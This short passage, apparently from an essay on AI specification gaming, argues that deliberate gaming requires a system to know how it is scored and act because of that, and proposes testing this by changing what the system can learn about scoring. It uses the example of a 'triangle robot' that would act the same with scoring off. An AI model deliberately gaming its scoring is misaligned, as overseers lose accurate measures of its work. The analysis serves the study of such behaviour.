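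Deliberate gaming also requires that the system have information about how it will be scored and act as it does because of that information. A test for this would change what the system can learn about the scoring while keeping the task the same. That change would not have affected the triangle robot, which would have driven to the same sheet of paper with the scoring program switched off.
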